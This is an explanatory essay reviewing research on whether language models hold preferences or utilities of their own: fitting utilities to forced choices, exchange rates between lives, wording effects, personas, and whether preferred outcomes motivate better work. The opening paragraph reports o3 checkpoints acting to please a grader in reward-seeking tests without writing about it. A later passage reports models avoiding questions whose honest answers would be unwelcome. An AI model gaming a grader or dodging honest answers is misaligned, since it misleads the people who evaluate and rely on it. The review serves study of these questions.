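Deciding whether to please a grader or a user takes much less reasoning than a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a model could easily make that choice without writing about it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned in writing about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so they made some of these choices without any written reasoning about the grader. In those cases, evidence of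 what the model was pursuing has to come from its activations or from how its behaviour changes when its beliefs change.

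## Utilities fitted to the choices of language models

Another way to build a utility for a language model is to ask it which outcome it prefers in each of thousands of pairs, then fit a function to the answers. Zhou and Ackerman did this for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). On average, the fitted functions correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose between tasks in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), and found that more capable models chose more consistently.

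A utility function fitted to a language model's choices is a personal utility, because an analyst assigns it from outside. Three claims about the function are easy to confuse: that it summarises the choices the model has made, that it predicts what the model will do in new situations, and that something in the model represents it and drives the choices. It would be a private utility only if the third claim were true.

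### From forced choices to a utility

Zhou and Ackerman used a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, who had applied it to 23 older models. It works as follows:

1. Write 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" or "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. Show the model two of them, labelled A and B, and ask which implied state of the world it would prefer. The model must answer with a single letter.
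3. Ask the same question 20 times, ten times in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
4. Give every outcome a mean and a variance, and adjust these numbers until they reproduce the recorded frequencies as closely as possible.
5. Add more pairs, favouring outcomes that have similar means and few comparisons so far, and fit again.
6. Use the result to predict the model's choices for pairs that played no part in the fit.

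By default this takes about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or roughly 180,000 answers from each model.

The fit assumes that the utility of an outcome varies at random from one question to the next, following a bell curve. The model picks whichever outcome happens to have the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

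where μ is an outcome's mean, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model picks x about 76% of the time. If both variances are 0.1, it picks x about 99% of the time. In the 1999 theory only the order of the utilities matters, but here the gaps matter too, because they determine how often the model picks the outcome with the lower mean.

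Mazeika and colleagues report that utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92.0% of the held-out choices. The same procedure predicted only 50.3% of the choices of a program that answered at random, so it doesn't find a ranking where there is none. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The largest models produced a cycle less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that chose at random from each pair.

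Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, which is the value the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires.

These numbers are good evidence that one function can summarise a model's answers to this kind of question. A random program would fail the test, and so would a model that answered each question without regard to the others.

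### The price of a life

One set of questions was about saving different numbers of people from different countries. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the utilities,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of people saved. Setting two countries' curves equal gives an exchange rate between their lives. By this calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

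The calculation can turn a slight preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, b is higher by 0.23 for one of them, and all the variances are 1. With equal numbers of people, the model would choose the favoured country only about 56% of the time. But saving more people raises the utility so slowly that the other country would need ten times as many people for the two options to be equally likely to be chosen.

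Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale, where every point favoured one country or the other, its answers again produced a ranking. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle point in every comparison, which put all 11 countries level.

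Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and didn't calculate exchange rates, so they didn't test the ten-to-one figure. The two results are compatible, because a model might declare no preference whenever it can and still lean the same way each time it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny ranking nationalities if asked directly. But a lean that disappears when the model can decline to choose is weak evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one.

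The wording of the question is also a problem, because asking which state of the world the model would prefer doesn't make clear that choosing one group means letting the other die. The model could be comparing two pieces of good news, and it may prefer one for reasons unrelated to the worth of the people in it.

### Order, format and wording

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered A, the first option, regardless of the order in which they were listed. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. When they raised the amount to $10,000, GPT-4o chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each option, which made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate for many models.

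This explains the car example well, but a bias towards one letter can also be just a bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the absence of such a bias as a condition to test before interpreting a model's choices as stable preferences. Wang and colleagues remove the bias when they estimate how strong a preference is, but not when they count cycles, because they consider cyclic choices incoherent whether the cause is position or a muddled utility. After they excluded models with strong position biases, the link between capability and consistency weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for work tasks.

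Mazeika and colleagues also translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the questions, changed the labels, and placed the questions after long stretches of software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues found much less stability in five models that answered opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In another test, where the models rated cover letters written in different cultural styles, asking them to give reasons first significantly changed their ratings on three of six cultural dimensions.

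Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured. The list of 500 outcomes includes items as different as an asteroid impact and a ceramic mug. A model can reverse many close pairs in such a list and still keep its broad order, so the correlation stays high. Comparisons between nationalities or cultural styles are more likely to involve close pairs.

People's moral judgements also depend on order and wording. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these effects are larger in language models. Sensitivity to wording therefore doesn't prove that models have no preferences, unless we are willing to conclude the same about people. But it does mean that an analyst should specify the kind of question along with the utility.

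### Several rankings in one model

A model can also answer as someone else. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was a particular politician, asked it the usual questions, and fitted utilities to the answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, and those for Sanders and Donald Trump at 0.13. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports separate fits for a model's usual assistant character and six others, including a slacker and a mathematician. No two of the seven sets of utilities correlated above 0.51. One network can clearly produce several quite different rankings, though the researchers were looking for distinct characters, and another set might have been more alike.

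A utility fitted to the assistant's answers therefore describes a character that the network plays by default. This is useful to know because most users meet that character. But a good fit is not enough to show that the network has a utility of its own. If it were, a good fit to the network's answers as Sanders would show that it also had Sanders's utility.

Even a single character may not have a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that several rankings predict a model's preferences better than one does. For example, a model might rank three jokes in the order x, y, z a third of the time, y, z, x another third, and z, x, y the rest. It would then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, each two-thirds of the time. No set of means can reproduce this, because x's mean would have to be higher than y's, y's higher than z's, and z's higher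 than x's.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In most of these studies, researchers ask a model what it would prefer, and its answer has no consequences. Economists call such answers stated preferences, as distinct from the preferences revealed by actual choices. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applied this distinction to language models by comparing the principles they endorse in general with their choices in detailed scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that the scenarios were still hypothetical. A model that reads about a runaway trolley, for example, has no reason to think it controls one.

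The gap between what models say they prefer and what they choose also depends heavily on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when models could give a neutral answer to general questions about their preferences, their stated preferences agreed much better with their forced choices in scenarios, because the neutral option filtered out weak preferences. When the scenarios also allowed neutral answers, many models consistently chose them, and agreement fell to around zero or below.

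Wang and colleagues had each model choose a task and then carry it out. In one experiment, the model could do either a certain number of items or twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same length of output, models were usually more likely to pick the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, and this difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they tended to avoid those to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

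Wang and colleagues based some of their questions on what models write when they can write anything, and nearly all of the models' favoursome questions were among these. Given that freedom, the 20 models wrote 400 essays, and one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative". Wang and colleagues call the preference for these questions "leisure"-seeking. A simpler explanation is that the same tendency leads a model to write a certain kind of text and to pick questions that call for it. If so, neither the essays nor the choices show that the model values leisure.

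They conclude that models seem to have their own "private" preferences, much as individual people do. By "private" they mean that the preferences don't serve the developers' or users' aims and don't seem to come from deliberate training. They define a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, so in the terms of the 1999 theory they have found personal utilities. A private utility in that theory can come entirely from the developers.

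### Whether a preferred outcome works as an incentive

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the outcomes a model ranks highly also motivate it. They asked their seven models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and said that if the model's work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. One version named an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and another named one from the bottom third. Three other language models then judged which piece of work was better, without being told which outcome the prompt had named.

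| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the first prompt produced better work |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do well | No such urging | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The promised outcome made no reliable difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The other rows rule out some explanations, because they show that the models could do better work, that the judges could detect it, and that a promise in the prompt could affect quality, at least when it was to fund something harmful. High-ranked outcomes also didn't improve the work compared with offering no outcome. That comparison is needed because both outcomes in the main one were often good, since saving people of a low-ranked nationality still saves lives.

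The fitted utilities do still predict some new behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Slama and colleagues, cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. The utilities seem to predict other choices and recommendations better than they predict effort.

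Results from games are similarly mixed. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to preference questions to predict their choices in the last round of a game, with no later rounds to plan for. The predictions covered the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality between them and an environmental outcome. The most consistent errors were about the model's own payoff.

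### Medical decisions and self-reports

Choices also depend on beliefs, as Hausman argued about people. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured beliefs and choices separately. They gave a model a patient's details and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain illness. They also asked it whether to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the weights on each kind of error that would best explain the model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated.

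Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness costs 4, and deferring costs 0.5. If the probability of illness is 30%, diagnosing it has an expected cost of 0.7, ruling it out 1.2, and deferring 0.5, so the model should defer. At 60%, diagnosing it costs only 0.4 and becomes the best choice. An analyst who sees where a model switches from one decision to another can therefore work out the ratios between the costs. (Yamin and colleagues allow for mistakes with the same exponential rule that the bar agents use.)

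The fitted costs described the models' decisions fairly well. When Yamin and colleagues asked the models what costs they were using, none accurately described the costs that explained its decisions. The models also had trouble adopting costs that a user specified. Asking a model for its utility is thus a poor substitute for fitting one. But fitting has a weakness too, because it assumes that the probability a model states is close to the one that guides its decision.

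### Goals that someone has assigned

*Utility Engineering* looks for goals that nobody gave the model, whereas tests of goal-directedness usually give the model a goal in the prompt and measure how fully it pursues that goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares a model's performance on four main tasks with what its measured abilities would allow. It found that most models fell short of full goal-directedness. This fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did better work when the prompt urged them to, since they must have had unused ability.

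A model could therefore rank an outcome highly and do little to bring it about, or work hard at a user's request for an outcome it ranks low. Good performance doesn't show which goal it has, either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that a system with a goal its developers didn't intend may still be helpful, because being helpful serves that goal.

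### Evidence from inside the model

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activations of some models as they read descriptions of outcomes, to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility. The probes predicted the choices of a model with one billion weights little better than chance, but for a model with 70 billion they were nearly as accurate as the fitted utilities.

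This is the best evidence in the paper that something in a model represents the utility, but it doesn't show that the representation causes the choices. A network trained on human writing may well represent how welcome people find events because that helps it predict what they will write.

They also tried to change a model's utilities by training a small Llama model to answer the choice questions as a simulated assembly of American citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities, but the training adjusted the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B", so it may have changed only how the model answers such questions, and not any stored ranking that it uses elsewhere. On open questions, the model named its highest-utility option 36.6% of the time before the training and 30.0% afterwards.

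A good fit doesn't show that a model has a utility of its own, and Zhou and Ackerman's results don't show that it lacks one. A network might use a stored ranking only to answer questions about preferences, much as a router might use its utility routine only for routing. By the 1999 definition, that would still be a private utility, though a much less worrying one than a goal that guided everything the model did. Steering the activations that the probes read could help to settle the question, if researchers checked whether the model's advice and the quality of its work changed along with its choices.
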